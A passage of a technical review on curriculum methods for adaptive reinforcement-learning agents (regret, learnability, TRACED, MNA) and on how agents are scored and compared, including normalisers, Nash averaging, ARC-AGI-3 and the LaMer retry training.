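DeepMind trained one agent with the no-op filter, one with PLR and one on uniformly sampled tasks. Both selectors led to much higher median scores than uniform sampling, in the first trial as well as after adaptation. Agents trained with either selector also needed fewer training steps and less computation to reach a given score. The tasks chosen by both selectors became more complex during training, for example by having more rules, even though neither selector measures complexity.

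PLR did better than the no-op filter, especially with more trials. The team infers that a regret-based curriculum particularly helps an agent learn to adapt over longer periods. But PLR also measured performance in the last trial, while the filter used single-trial episodes, and that difference alone might explain the result. When the team counted total computation, the filter did slightly better early on, perhaps because testing each candidate ten times produced better tasks at the start.

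DeepMind ran only one training run per method, as in its other comparisons. The gap between either selector and uniform sampling is still large enough to be convincing, but the ranking of the two selectors is less certain. DeepMind used PLR for its main agents but the no-op filter for most of its experiments on model size, memory and the number of tasks.

### Fitness as a measure of capability

For two kinds of task, fitness does not reliably show whether an agent has mastered the task (low fitness) or is still learning it (high fitness), even if the agent's value estimates are perfect.

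One is a solvable task that the agent never solves. The agent predicts zero reward and receives none, so its error is 0 + γ × 0 − 0 = 0. Regret is as large as it can be, but fitness is the same as on a mastered task. AdA may have been in this position with Spacer Tool, where it never discovered that it could push one object with another.

The other is a task whose result depends on chance alone. If a coin flip decides whether the agent gets a reward of 1 or 0, the best estimate is 0.5, and the error is always 0.5. The agent can't do any better, so regret is zero, but the task could keep a high fitness forever. Random tasks in XLand are mostly free of this problem because each reset restores almost the same starting position.

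The table gives the values for single-step trials, where success earns 1 and p is the agent's success rate. The last column gives an alternative measure called learnability.

| Task | Regret | Average TD error | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solved half the time, but always solvable | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Solvable, but never solved | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
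| Coin flip | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The TD error can't distinguish a half-learned task from one whose outcome is random, or a mastered task from one the agent has no idea how to solve. Ignoring unsolved tasks may be reasonable during training, because the agent can't learn from them yet, but during evaluation it hides the failures that someone would want to know about.

### Whether regret estimates track regret

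In practice, value estimates are far from perfect, which causes further errors. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) examines the two most common estimates of regret. At each step, *positive value loss* (PVL) averages the TD errors over the coming steps and counts the result only if it is positive, meaning the agent did better than expected. *Maximum Monte Carlo* (MaxMC) takes the highest reward the agent has earned on a task and subtracts the agent's current value estimates.

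Rutherford and colleagues used a simulated robot that steers to a goal with a laser sensor. They took an agent trained with PLR and MaxMC, collected 2,500 tasks spread evenly across success rates, and ran the agent on them again. Neither MaxMC nor PVL reliably picked out the tasks that the agent solved only sometimes. MaxMC rose slightly with the success rate. PVL was weakly related to whether a task was at the edge of the agent's ability, but it varied so much that it was also high for many solved tasks. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the agent couldn't estimate values well because it saw so little of its surroundings.

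They conclude that these estimates track success rather than regret, so agents spend much of their training on tasks they have already mastered. On solvable tasks of this kind, regret is roughly 1 − p, so an estimate that rises with success ranks tasks in the wrong order. The relation in their data is weak, though, so the estimates are better described as noise with a slight bias towards easy tasks. They didn't test AdA's fitness, which uses absolute one-step errors from the last trial, but it may well share the bias because it also tends to grow with reward.

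Selecting tasks by regret itself worked well when it could be calculated. An agent trained on the solvable tasks with the highest 1 − p performed as well as any other in the study. Without the restriction to solvable tasks, the same rule performed poorly because it selected impossible ones.

### Learnability

Rutherford and colleagues replaced estimated regret with *learnability*, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a task. Earlier work on curricula had also used this measure. It is zero for tasks the agent always or never solves and highest, at 0.25, for tasks it solves half the time. Rutherford and colleagues interpret p as the chance of a useful success and 1 − p as the room for improvement. The product is also the variance of the result of one attempt, scored 0 or 1.

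The *Sampling for Learnability* method tests 5,000 random tasks by default and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. Half of each training batch comes from these tasks, and the other half is random. The search repeats after every 50 updates to the agent. The extra attempts take up most of the computing time, which stays low only if the simulator is fast.

The method beat PLR and uniform sampling in the four environments tested. One was XLand-MiniGrid, the open grid-world version of XLand, where agents had to adapt to hidden rules and every method had about the same computing time as PLR. In single-robot navigation, all the methods had similar average success, but this one did better on the tasks that each agent found hardest.

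A task decided by a coin flip gets the highest possible learnability, because p = 0.5, though no agent can get better at it. Rutherford and colleagues restrict their method to tasks that have no chance events and only two outcomes. For an adaptive agent, p would also have to be the success rate in the last trial. In the four-lever task, for example, learnability for the perfect agent is 0.19 in the first trial but 0 in the fourth.

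A low success rate can also mean that the agent is pursuing something other than the task's goal. Mitsides and colleagues used learnability to choose among training tasks that a language model wrote as code for the game Craftax. The game already rewards collecting resources and eating, and without an extra incentive the agent pursued these rewards and ignored the new task's goal. Its failures then looked the same as failures on a task that was too hard. They solved this by adding a bonus for reaching the goal, worth at least twice the agent's usual total reward in the game. The full system earned 17% more reward than the best alternative, but that gain reflects the generated tasks as well as the method of choosing among them.

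### Newer estimates of regret

Other researchers have tried to improve the estimates of regret instead of replacing them. Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, point out that an agent can play badly because it doesn't know what its actions will do, as well as because it misjudges their value. They train a separate network to predict the next observation, then add its average error to PVL:

estimated regret = PVL + α × (average prediction error)

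Their method also estimates how much training on one task helps with others, which they call *co-learnability*. They measure it as the average fall in estimated regret on the tasks the agent replays next. A task's priority depends on both quantities.

On 12 unfamiliar mazes, the TRACED agent solved 66% on average after 10,000 updates. The table compares it with agents trained by other methods.

| Method | 10,000 updates | 20,000 updates |
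|---|---|---|
| TRACED | 66% | not reported |
| ACCEL | 54% | 60% |
| PLR | 45% | 65% |
| Uniform sampling | 23% | 41% |

TRACED clearly learned faster, but its result is no better than PLR's after 20,000 updates. Cho and colleagues stopped at 10,000 because performance fluctuated later in a longer run. It is therefore unclear whether TRACED eventually produces better agents or only reaches a similar level sooner.

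It is also unclear which part of the method matters. In one comparison, removing the prediction error lowered the average from 70% to 40%, while removing co-learnability lowered it only to 65%. In another, Cho and colleagues set the weight of each part to zero in turn, which should have the same effect, and got 60% and 50% respectively. Runs with the same settings apparently differ a great deal.

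Adding a prediction error creates a new version of the coin-flip problem. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the error becomes noisy when the environment is highly random. For example, a flickering light could make a cooking task look hard even if the light doesn't affect the cooking. The co-learnability term might offset this, because practice wouldn't reduce the error from the flicker, but it is only one term in the sum.

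Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, object that PVL counts moments when the agent does better than expected, whereas a hard task is usually one where it does worse. MaxMC needs at least one good result on the task, which is unlikely if the task is hard. Their alternative, *Maximised Negative Advantage* (MNA), looks for moments when the agent was in a promising position and then lost it. Let W_m be the reward from step t up to m steps later, plus the estimated value of the state reached by then, with the usual discounting. The estimated regret over n steps is

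max(W_0, W_1, …, W_n) − W_n

Suppose the robot cook's estimate rises to 0.6 when it sees the key to the pantry, then falls to 0.1 because it walks past. If it has earned no reward and we ignore discounting, the estimated regret is 0.5. The reasoning is that a better policy could have repeated the same actions until it saw the key, then gone on to earn at least 0.6. This holds only if the same actions always have the same results and the value estimates are accurate. The full measure averages over different values of n and all the steps of the attempt.

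An agent can also overestimate its prospects on an impossible task, so Mead and colleagues set MNA to zero if the agent has never solved the task. This excludes impossible tasks, but also solvable ones the agent has yet to solve. MNA also doesn't handle coin flips. The agent expects 0.5, and each time it gets 0, MNA counts the shortfall as regret.

Mead and colleagues tested MNA in grid mazes, with eight training runs per method. It outperformed PVL and MaxMC when combined with either PLR or ACCEL. The advantage was larger in a version where the agent sometimes has to fetch a key to open a door. There, PLR did extremely badly with PVL and MaxMC, and Sampling for Learnability also did poorly. They suggest that learnability considers only the final outcome, which may not be enough to find the few mazes that need the key. They got the best results by also training a network to build each maze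 while the agent explores it, but this took about four times as long as PLR or ACCEL.

Learnability therefore performed best in one set of environments and poorly in another, so it is too early to call any of these measures the best. The agents in the TRACED and MNA experiments also did not get several trials per task, so the results don't show which measure would work best for last-trial fitness.

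### Why one agent's tasks are an unfair test

A benchmark made of tasks at the edge of one agent's ability leaves out tasks that are trivial or hopeless for that agent, but it is biased against that agent. Suppose there are 200 tasks and two agents, X and Y. X solves the first 100 tasks half the time and the other 100 every time, while Y does the opposite, so both succeed 75% of the time overall. Selecting the tasks with the highest learnability for X gives the first 100, where X scores 50% and Y scores 100%. Selecting by learnability for Y reverses the result.

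Selecting the tasks an agent fails most often also picks out tasks where it was just unlucky. If an agent solves each of 10,000 tasks 90% of the time and gets ten attempts at each, it will fail at least four times on about 128 of them. Its measured success rate on those tasks is 60% or less, but it would still solve them 90% of the time on a second run. When Rutherford and colleagues looked for each agent's worst tasks among 10,000 solvable ones, they reran the agent on the selected tasks and reported only the new results. This removes the effect of luck, but each agent still faces a different set of tasks. They also compared pairs of training methods task by task on the same 10,000, which avoids selecting tasks to suit either method.

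DeepMind drew AdA's test tasks at random from the task generator, so they likewise weren't chosen by fitness. Testing every agent on the same tasks treats the agents equally, but the tasks still differ in length, difficulty and how much reward they offer.

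## Comparing agents across unlike tasks

Even when every agent attempts the same tasks, ranking the agents requires combining results from different tasks, and there is no neutral way to do this. Dividing rewards by a reference value, taking a percentile and solving for the equilibrium of a game all favour some tasks over others, and they can rank the same agents differently. In tests of language models, the software around a model also affects the comparison, and can raise the model's score on a task from zero to nearly perfect.

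### Why raw rewards do not compare

An agent in XLand earns reward on every frame while its goal holds, so a 40-second trial can yield up to four times as much reward as a 10-second one. The maximum also depends on the layout. If the fastest route to the goal takes 35 of the 40 seconds, even a perfect agent earns reward for only five. Outside XLand, the scale of reward is often arbitrary, since one game may award single points and another thousands.

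Other players can also change how much reward an agent can get. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, which introduced XLand, a task includes the policies of the other players. An agent can therefore get more reward hiding from a clumsy seeker than from a skilled one in the same game.

Tasks also differ in how many trials an agent needs. In the four-lever task, the best agent without prior knowledge always succeeds in the fourth trial. With eight levers, it succeeds in the fourth trial only half the time, so a score of 0.5 in that trial is optimal with eight levers but poor with four.

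### AdA's normaliser

DeepMind corrected for scale, length and attainable reward by dividing the reward on each task by a normaliser for that task. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* describes how the team further trained a copy of AdA on the test tasks themselves. The normaliser is the highest last-trial reward this copy earned on the task with any number of trials up to 13, which stands in for what AdA could achieve with unlimited practice.

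Each task has one normaliser, which applies to every number of trials k. The score therefore doesn't correct for tasks that need more trials than others. A separate normaliser for each k would correct for this, but it would also hide adaptation. In the four-lever task, the ideal agent's curve of k/4 would become a flat line at 1.

A score can exceed 1 because the normaliser is what one agent achieved, which may not be the maximum. If the fine-tuned copy earned 100 and another agent finds a faster route that earns 110, that agent scores 1.1. Random variation between test runs can also push a score above 1. A much larger error is possible if the copy never learned the task. If it earned 2 by luck and a real solution earns 200, an agent that finds the solution would score 100, and that one score would largely determine an average over many tasks.

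An agent's score also depends on where the scale puts zero. AdA's scale starts at no reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual scale for Atari video games, where a random player gets 0 and an average human gets 1. If random play earns 7 points, a human 10 and an agent 8, dividing by the human's result gives the agent 0.8, but measuring from random play gives it (8 − 7)/(10 − 7) ≈ 0.33.

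### How a normaliser can reverse a ranking

Agent A earns 100 on one task and 2 on another, while Agent B earns 50 and 6. The table shows their scores with two plausible pairs of normalisers.

| Normalisers | A's scores | A's mean | B's scores | B's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 10 | 1.00 and 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 and 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 200 and 6 | 0.50 and 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.25 and 1.00 | 0.63 |

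A leads in the first row and B in the second, although neither agent's behaviour changed. Within a single task, a normaliser can't change the order, because it divides both agents' rewards by the same number. But in an average over tasks, a smaller normaliser gives a task's rewards more weight. A earns 50 more than B on the first task and B earns 4 more on the second, so A leads only if the first normaliser is less than 12.5 times the second.

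Agarwal and colleagues found similar distortions in published results. The agent DreamerV2 scored more than 50 times the human level on the Atari game James Bond. That game alone adds about 0.9 to the agent's average over the 55 games tested, almost as much as human-level play on all the others would. On Procgen, a set of 16 games, researchers often divided agents' scores by the score of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which produced a few very large ratios that dominated the mean. Agarwal and colleagues recommend normalizing by each game's estimated minimum and maximum scores instead.

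### The 20th percentile and its alternatives

DeepMind usually summarised AdA's results on the generated test tasks by the 20th percentile score, to keep a few huge scores from dominating. If the 20th percentile is 0.5, the agent scores at least 0.5 on 80% of the tasks. This measures coverage, or how well the agent does across most of the test.

Suppose a steady agent scores 0.5 on each of 100 tasks, while an uneven one scores 0.9 on 75 tasks and 0 on the other 25. The table compares them on the 20th percentile and four other measures. The *interquartile mean* drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. The *optimality gap* is the average amount by which scores fall short of 1, so lower is better.

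| Measure | Steady agent | Uneven agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Median | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Interquartile mean | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Optimality gap | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 20th percentile | 0.50 | 0 |

Only the 20th percentile puts the steady agent first. This measure suits someone who needs a robot to cope with most kitchens, but it ignores how far an agent exceeds the threshold and how it performs on the worst fifth of the tasks. If the uneven agent failed on 15 tasks instead of 25, its 20th percentile would jump from 0 to 0.9. The AdA team reports that its results held across a range of percentiles, so such a jump probably doesn't explain them.

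Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean because extreme scores don't dominate it and it varies less between training runs than the median. But in this example it discards the 25 tasks on which the uneven agent fails. They also propose the *probability of improvement*, which is the chance that one agent beats another on a randomly chosen task. That chance is 75% for the uneven agent, but it would still be 75% if the agent won by only 0.01 on each task it wins.

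A *performance profile* gives a fuller picture by plotting the share of results above each possible score. The steady agent's profile is 100% up to a score of 0.5 and then zero. The uneven agent's is 75% up to 0.9. If one agent's curve is never below another's and is higher somewhere, that agent does at least as well at every threshold. Agarwal and colleagues note that this rarely happens on benchmarks with many tasks.

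The original XLand team also measured agents by several percentiles of their normalised scores rather than by one number, and trained them to improve on all of these percentiles. The team recalculated the normalisation as agents improved across generations. This helps steer training but complicates comparisons between generations, because the same reward can give a different score later.

### Uncertainty in the ranking

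Any of these summaries can also change if researchers repeat the experiment. To test this, Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on Atari 100k, a set of 26 games that allows an agent only two to three hours of play per game. They then drew smaller samples of runs to imitate published studies, most of which had used three or five runs. They found that a reliable median would have required 50 to 100 runs. An algorithm called OTR had scored higher than one called DER in the published results, but the larger sample suggested that DER may be better.

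Differences in evaluation procedure sometimes affected scores more than differences between algorithms did. Researchers usually report an agent's performance at the end of training, but some had reported its maximum over several evaluations. When Agarwal and colleagues evaluated DER with the procedure used for a rival algorithm, CURL, DER scored far above CURL's published result. On Procgen, they estimated only a 40–50% chance that a newer method would beat prioritised level replay on a random game, although the newer method's developers had claimed an improvement.

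Their remedy is to report a range, using a *stratified bootstrap*. For each task, this method draws at random from the existing runs, allowing repeats, until it has as many as before. It then calculates the summary score, and repeats the process many times. The range is the middle 95% of these scores. Agarwal and colleagues found that this works well with about ten runs per task but makes the range too narrow with three.

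In most of its comparisons between versions of AdA, DeepMind trained each version only once, so we can't tell how much the results would vary between training runs. The large number of test tasks reduces a different uncertainty, which comes from the particular tasks drawn. If an agent passes some threshold on 80% of 1,000 random tasks, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points. That margin applies only to tasks from the same generator.

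### Comparing the whole adaptation curve

For the hand-made tasks, DeepMind took the median score for each k and ranked one agent above another only if it was at least as good for every k and better for some k. This *Pareto rule* leaves many pairs of agents tied. It also ignores the size of the differences, so an agent that is 0.01 worse in the first trial and 0.5 better in the thirteenth ties with the other agent.

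No single number per agent can reproduce the Pareto rule, because its ties don't work like equal scores. Agent P scores 0.5 with one trial and 0.8 with thirteen, Q scores 0.3 and 0.9, and R scores 0.4 and 0.7. P beats R at both trial counts, and Q ties with both P and R. If tied agents had equal scores, P and R would both have Q's score, and P could not rank above R.

DeepMind nevertheless wanted a single number and used *Nash averaging*, which *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposed as a way to compare agents without choosing task weights by hand. The method treats the table of scores as a game between two players. One picks a mixture of agents to maximize the score, and the other picks a mixture of tasks to minimize it. At a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player can do better by changing only their own mixture. The equilibrium mixture of tasks supplies the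 weights, and each agent's Nash average is its score under those weights. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads the weights most evenly.

Balduzzi and colleagues originally set this up as a larger game in which each player picks both agents and tasks. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) proves that the simpler game gives the same averages.

The main advantage of Nash averaging is that duplicate tasks don't change the scores. Suppose one robot makes perfect soup but can't bake, and another bakes perfectly but can't make soup. On a test with nine soups and one cake, their ordinary averages are 0.9 and 0.1. Nash averaging gives half the weight to the cake and divides the other half among the nine soups, so both robots get 0.5.

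Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to 20 Atari players, including a human, on 54 games. The human tied with the best agents, so the researchers concluded that the agents had not yet surpassed human performance. This conclusion is too strong, because every player with a positive weight at the equilibrium necessarily ties for first place. The result shows that the human does as well as the best agents on some mixture of the games, but it doesn't establish that this mixture is a fair measure of skill at Atari.

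In DeepMind's version, the second player picks values of k instead of tasks. The AdA paper claims that any two agents tied under the Pareto rule get the same Nash average. The example with P, Q and R shows that this is not always true.

| Agent | k = 1 | k = 13 | Nash average, scores as given | Nash average, each k rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Q | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
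| R | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.17 |

Q and R tie under the Pareto rule but get different Nash averages in both columns. More seriously, the average in the first column measures only first attempts, because adaptive agents score lowest with one trial and the player who wants low scores therefore always picks k = 1. Rescaling the scores at each k so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1 avoids this, and Balduzzi and colleagues did so for each Atari game. DeepMind may have done the same, but its description of the metric doesn't include this step. DeepMind used the metric only to choose training settings, so the published scores for AdA don't depend on it.

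Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The weights depend on which agents and tasks are in the table, the user loses control over the weights, and looking for the hardest mixture isn't always appropriate. A small change in the scores can also shift the weights abruptly. In one of their examples with three agents, the equilibrium moves from an even split between two agents to a single agent.

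*Nash without Numbers* (2026) uses a similar game but replaces the scores with grades. On each Atari game, an agent gets one of four grades based on its quartile among the agents compared. The normaliser doesn't affect rankings within a task, so grading avoids the reversal between A and B, which each win one task. However, grading discards the size of each win, and an agent's grade can change when someone adds or removes other agents.

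### Which tasks belong in the test

All these methods start from a list of tasks that somebody chose. With normalisers of 100 and 10, agent A beats agent B when the two types of task count equally, but B wins if the second type makes up more than five-ninths of the test. In general, if each of two agents is better than the other at some task, either can rank first depending on the mix of tasks. Nash averaging can ignore duplicate tasks, but it can't give weight to a skill that none of the tasks requires.

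Including every possible task doesn't solve the problem either. Balduzzi and colleagues discuss Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's well-known definition of intelligence, which covers all the tasks a computer could run and gives simpler ones more weight. Nobody can calculate the resulting score, and the weighting may favour the simplest tasks too heavily.

A high score on DeepMind's 1,000 generated test tasks shows that AdA can handle the generator's typical output. Those tasks hardly ever require pushing one object with another, so an agent that can't do this can still score almost as high.

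The 58 hand-made tasks, 30 for one player and 28 for two, partly fill this gap. DeepMind designed them to be easy for people to understand and to require different kinds of behaviour, so a researcher can watch an agent fail at one and see what it lacks. In Spacer Tool, for example, researchers could see that AdA failed to use an object as a tool. The 20th percentile over generated tasks could easily have hidden this failure.

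Hand-made tasks reflect their designers' ideas about what matters, and the 30 tasks here are not a random sample. Their median score would be different if DeepMind had added five more tool-use tasks. DeepMind also used the hand-made tasks to rank versions of AdA and choose the training settings for its best agent, then compared that agent with people on the single-player ones. AdA never trained on these tasks, but choosing settings that suited them may have raised its scores a little.

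### ARC-AGI-3 and the human baseline

Another option is to normalise scores against human performance. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a benchmark of small games that compares an AI system with people who are also seeing each game for the first time. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. Players get no instructions and aren't told the goal. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones.

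There are 25 public games and 110 private ones. The Foundation made the private games harder than the public ones and different from them, so that developers can't prepare by practising on the public games. It uses half of the private games to test commercial models and keeps the other half for a competition.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games refers to this standard and doesn't mean that a typical person would solve them all.

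The score measures how few actions a system needs compared with people. If the human baseline for level l is h_l actions and the system takes a_l, its score for that level is

S_l = min(1.15, h_l / a_l)²

or 0 if it doesn't finish. The baseline comes from ranking the people who completed the level by their number of actions and taking the one in the middle, which is third place out of four or five. Squaring makes inefficiency more costly, so a system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2 and so on. The score for the game is the weighted average, but it can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The final result is the average over all games.

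The table works through an invented game with five levels.

| Level and weight | Human baseline | System's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 15 | 30 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 30 | stopped after 150 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 6.63. Dividing by the total weight of 15 gives 44%. The system completed levels with a combined weight of 10, so the upper limit was 67% and had no effect.

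The description of the formula is inconsistent in two places. The text gives 115% as the highest score for a level, but the formula squares the limit of 1.15, which allows about 132%. Using 115% would lower the result here to 43%. The formula also assumes five levels, but the design rules call for at least six. Neither discrepancy matters much overall.

The official test stops a system on any level once it has taken five times the baseline number of actions, so a completed level scores at least 4%. The Foundation's example of a 1% score, for taking 100 actions against a baseline of 10, can't occur in that test.

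Like cumulative reward, and unlike AdA's last-trial score, this measure penalizes exploration. But the weights keep the penalty for early exploration small. In a five-level game, a system that uses its whole allowance to finish the first level loses at most 6.4 percentage points. The measure counts only actions in the game, so reasoning between moves doesn't lower the score, however long it takes. The Foundation reports the cost of each run separately.

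A human baseline is easier to interpret than a fine-tuned copy of the agent, but it has its own bias because it excludes people who gave up on a level. On a hard level, the agent is therefore compared only with the few people who finished. Hard levels also tend to come late in the game, where the weights are highest.

### The first scores

*ARC-AGI-3* reports very low scores for the leading models at launch in March 2026: 0.50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 0.40% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 0.20% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 0.10% for xAI's Grok-4.20. A model could score 0.50% by finishing only the first level of about four of the 55 games at human efficiency, so the order of the four models means very little.

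Scores had been higher in a preview competition in the summer of 2025. The winning entry scored 12.58% on three hidden games, with a network that used reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the picture. The runner-up scored 6.71%. According to the Foundation, both tried as many actions as they could, trying to find a winning combination.

The competition and launch scores aren't directly comparable. The competition used only three hidden games, and its entrants had built their systems for this kind of game. The official launch test used general-purpose models without special preparation.

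### A model or a whole system

At launch, the Foundation argued against using a *harness* in its official results. A harness is the software that manages a model's context, memory and tools during a test. Results with specially built harnesses go on a separate community leaderboard, where entrants report their own scores and the Foundation normally doesn't check them. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that in a variant of one game, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1%. In another game, the model scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The Duke harness let the model write code to search its own history of moves, and was developed using three of the public games. The Foundation concluded that scores from a specially built harness reflect its designers' intelligence as well as the model's.

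That is a good reason to exclude a harness written for this kind of game, but a weaker one for excluding context management in general. The official set-up in the spring already provided a simple form of memory by carrying the model's whole reply over to the next turn. It also let a company run its own tools out of sight behind the interface to its model, so a feature could count as part of the model or as a forbidden harness depending on where the company put it. The Foundation expected the best general ideas from harnesses to move into the models' own services over time.

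Another reason to rank the whole system applies to agents whose weights stay fixed. What such an agent learns during the test exists only in its context, so the software that decides what to keep there is part of how it learns. When DeepMind replaced AdA's transformer with a plain recurrent network, the agent stopped adapting, and it would be odd to call the transformer's memory external to the agent. By the same reasoning, 97.1% is a real result for Claude Opus 4.6 with the Duke harness, although only on that one game.

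It can't show that Claude Opus 4.6 is better than another model that ran without a harness, because both the model and the harness would differ. The harness alone could change the ranking, just as a new normaliser changed the order of A and B without any change in their play. To separate the two effects, the Foundation would have to run several models with several harnesses, including the context management each company designed for its own model.

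## Language-model agents that adapt between attempts

AdA stores its experience as network activity, which other models can't use. A language model's experience is text, so its harness can save it, shorten it or copy it into another prompt. This lets any language model carry information from one trial to the next while its weights stay fixed. But small models make poor use of this text unless they have been trained to use it, and researchers disagree about whether text can ever replace weight updates.

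### Transcripts, reflections and notes

The full transcript of every earlier trial is the most complete record, but it is long. ORBIT, the training method in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, uses transcripts alone. Its models can handle up to 32,768 *tokens* (words or parts of words), so its episodes have only three trials, even in small games.

A *reflection* is shorter. After a failed trial, the harness asks the model what went wrong and what to do differently, then puts the answer in the prompt for the next trial. A robot cook might write, "The pots are in the left-hand cabinet. Go there first." Reflexion, a method from 2023, does this with a model that has had no special training. The reflection may leave out a detail that matters later or blame the wrong mistake.

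Stored notes can last beyond a single task. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares several ways of keeping a model up to date, two of which, ACE and GEPA, change only its prompt. ACE keeps a playbook of advice, adding and dropping entries as the model gains experience. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the model's general instructions and keeps the versions that score best.

Agents that learn by editing notes can also lose what they learned earlier. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B worked through three unrelated sets of tasks, which involved using software tools, answering financial questions and answering biology questions. GEPA improved its accuracy on the financial questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared during the biology stage. With ACE, accuracy on the financial questions also fell during that stage. A single document was used for every task, and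 edits that helped with biology made it worse for finance.

### How LaMer trains an agent to retry

Asking a small model to reflect does little by itself. Jiang and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, three attempts at puzzles from Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes onto targets. It solved 12.9% of them with a plain prompt and 12.1% with Reflexion, which asks the model to reflect between attempts.

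Their method, LaMer, trains the model to make use of its retries. An episode works as follows:

1. The agent plays a trial. If it succeeds, the episode ends.
2. If it fails, the model writes a reflection on its mistakes and a plan for the next trial.
3. The task restarts from the same initial state, with the earlier transcripts and reflections in the context.
4. The episode ends after three trials at the latest.

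The outer loop then updates the weights. For an action in trial n, it counts the reward from that trial and a discounted share of the reward from later ones:

G_n = g_n + γ g_(n+1) + γ² g_(n+2) + …

where g_n is the reward in trial n and γ is the discount from one trial to the next, normally 0.6. The sum stops at the last trial of the episode. If success earns 1, and we ignore the discount within a trial, succeeding is worth 1 in the first trial, 0.6 in the second and 0.36 in the third. Each reflection also earns credit for the reward in the trial that follows it, so the model learns to write reflections that help.

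The discount factor γ determines how much exploration is worth. Suppose the agent has two trials left. A familiar plan has a 50% chance of working, but the agent would learn nothing useful if it failed. Exploring uses up the current trial but guarantees success in the next. The familiar plan is worth 0.5 and exploring is worth γ, so the agent should explore if γ is 0.6 but not if it is 0.4.

Jiang and colleagues found that 0.6 worked best in Sokoban and in Webshop, a simulated online shop where the agent must find a product that fits a description. In MineSweeper, where the agent must uncover all the safe cells on a board with hidden mines, 0.9 worked better. This makes sense if each trial restarts the same board, because whatever a failed trial reveals about the mines stays true in the next one.

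### LaMer's results

To make the comparison fair, Jiang and colleagues gave both kinds of training 24 trials per task in each update. Ordinary reinforcement learning ran them as separate trials, and LaMer grouped them into eight episodes of three. The strongest ordinary method was GiGPO, which compares several trials at the same task and reinforces the actions that led to better results. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent had solved after one trial and after three.

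| Method | Sokoban, 1 trial | 3 trials | MineSweeper, 1 trial | 3 trials | Webshop, 1 trial | 3 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion, untrained | 6.4 | 12.1 | 5.5 | 9.8 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| GiGPO | 41.6 | 44.1 | 52.0 | 55.1 | 73.4 | 75.2 |
| LaMer | 42.4 | 55.9 | 44.1 | 74.4 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

After three trials, LaMer leads GiGPO by about 12 points on Sokoban, 19 on MineSweeper and 14 on Webshop. (The paper's abstract gives 11, 14 and 19, with the figures for MineSweeper and Webshop swapped.) LaMer does worse than GiGPO in the first trial on MineSweeper and Webshop, so GiGPO would be better for a user who needs the task done at the first attempt. LaMer also took about twice as long to train, because the trials in an episode have to run one after another.

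These scores are pass@k, so they don't prove that LaMer learns from its failures. A fixed policy that solved every MineSweeper board with probability 0.441, LaMer's success rate in the first trial, would reach

1 − (1 − 0.441)³ ≈ 0.83

after three trials, which is higher than LaMer's 74.4%. A real fixed policy would do worse than this, because some boards are harder than others and it would keep failing on those. But part of LaMer's advantage could come simply from varying its moves. Jiang and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning made the agent's behaviour more uniform, while LaMer kept more of the original model's variety. An agent that repeats the same moves gains little from a retry.

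Comparing what the agents carried forward between attempts gives better evidence of learning. Agents trained with reflections alone solved 56.4% of Sokoban puzzles, while those trained with transcripts alone solved 34.8%. Nothing in Sokoban is hidden from the player, so the reflections probably helped by pointing out mistakes rather than by recording discoveries. Reflections alone also beat the default combination of transcripts and reflections in all three environments, by up to 6 points, which suggests that a small model gets more from a short plan than from a long record.

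LaMer kept its lead on harder versions of the same games. It was ahead by 10 points with the most boxes tested in Sokoban and by 5 with the most mines tested in MineSweeper. Jiang and colleagues also trained agents on four kinds of chore in ALFWorld, a text simulation of housework, and tested them on two others. LaMer succeeded in 81.0% of the tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1% for ordinary reinforcement learning, and in 50.2% of those that involved moving two objects, compared with 36.0%. The test chores were fairly similar to the training ones, which included heating and cleaning objects and moving single objects.

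### Rewarding the final trial

LaMer's reward favours an early success. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, wanted an agent that would use its early trials to study an opponent and then beat it, so they aimed to reward the final trial. Each trial after the first earns the change in reward since the one before:

D_n = R_n − R_(n−1), with R_0 = 0

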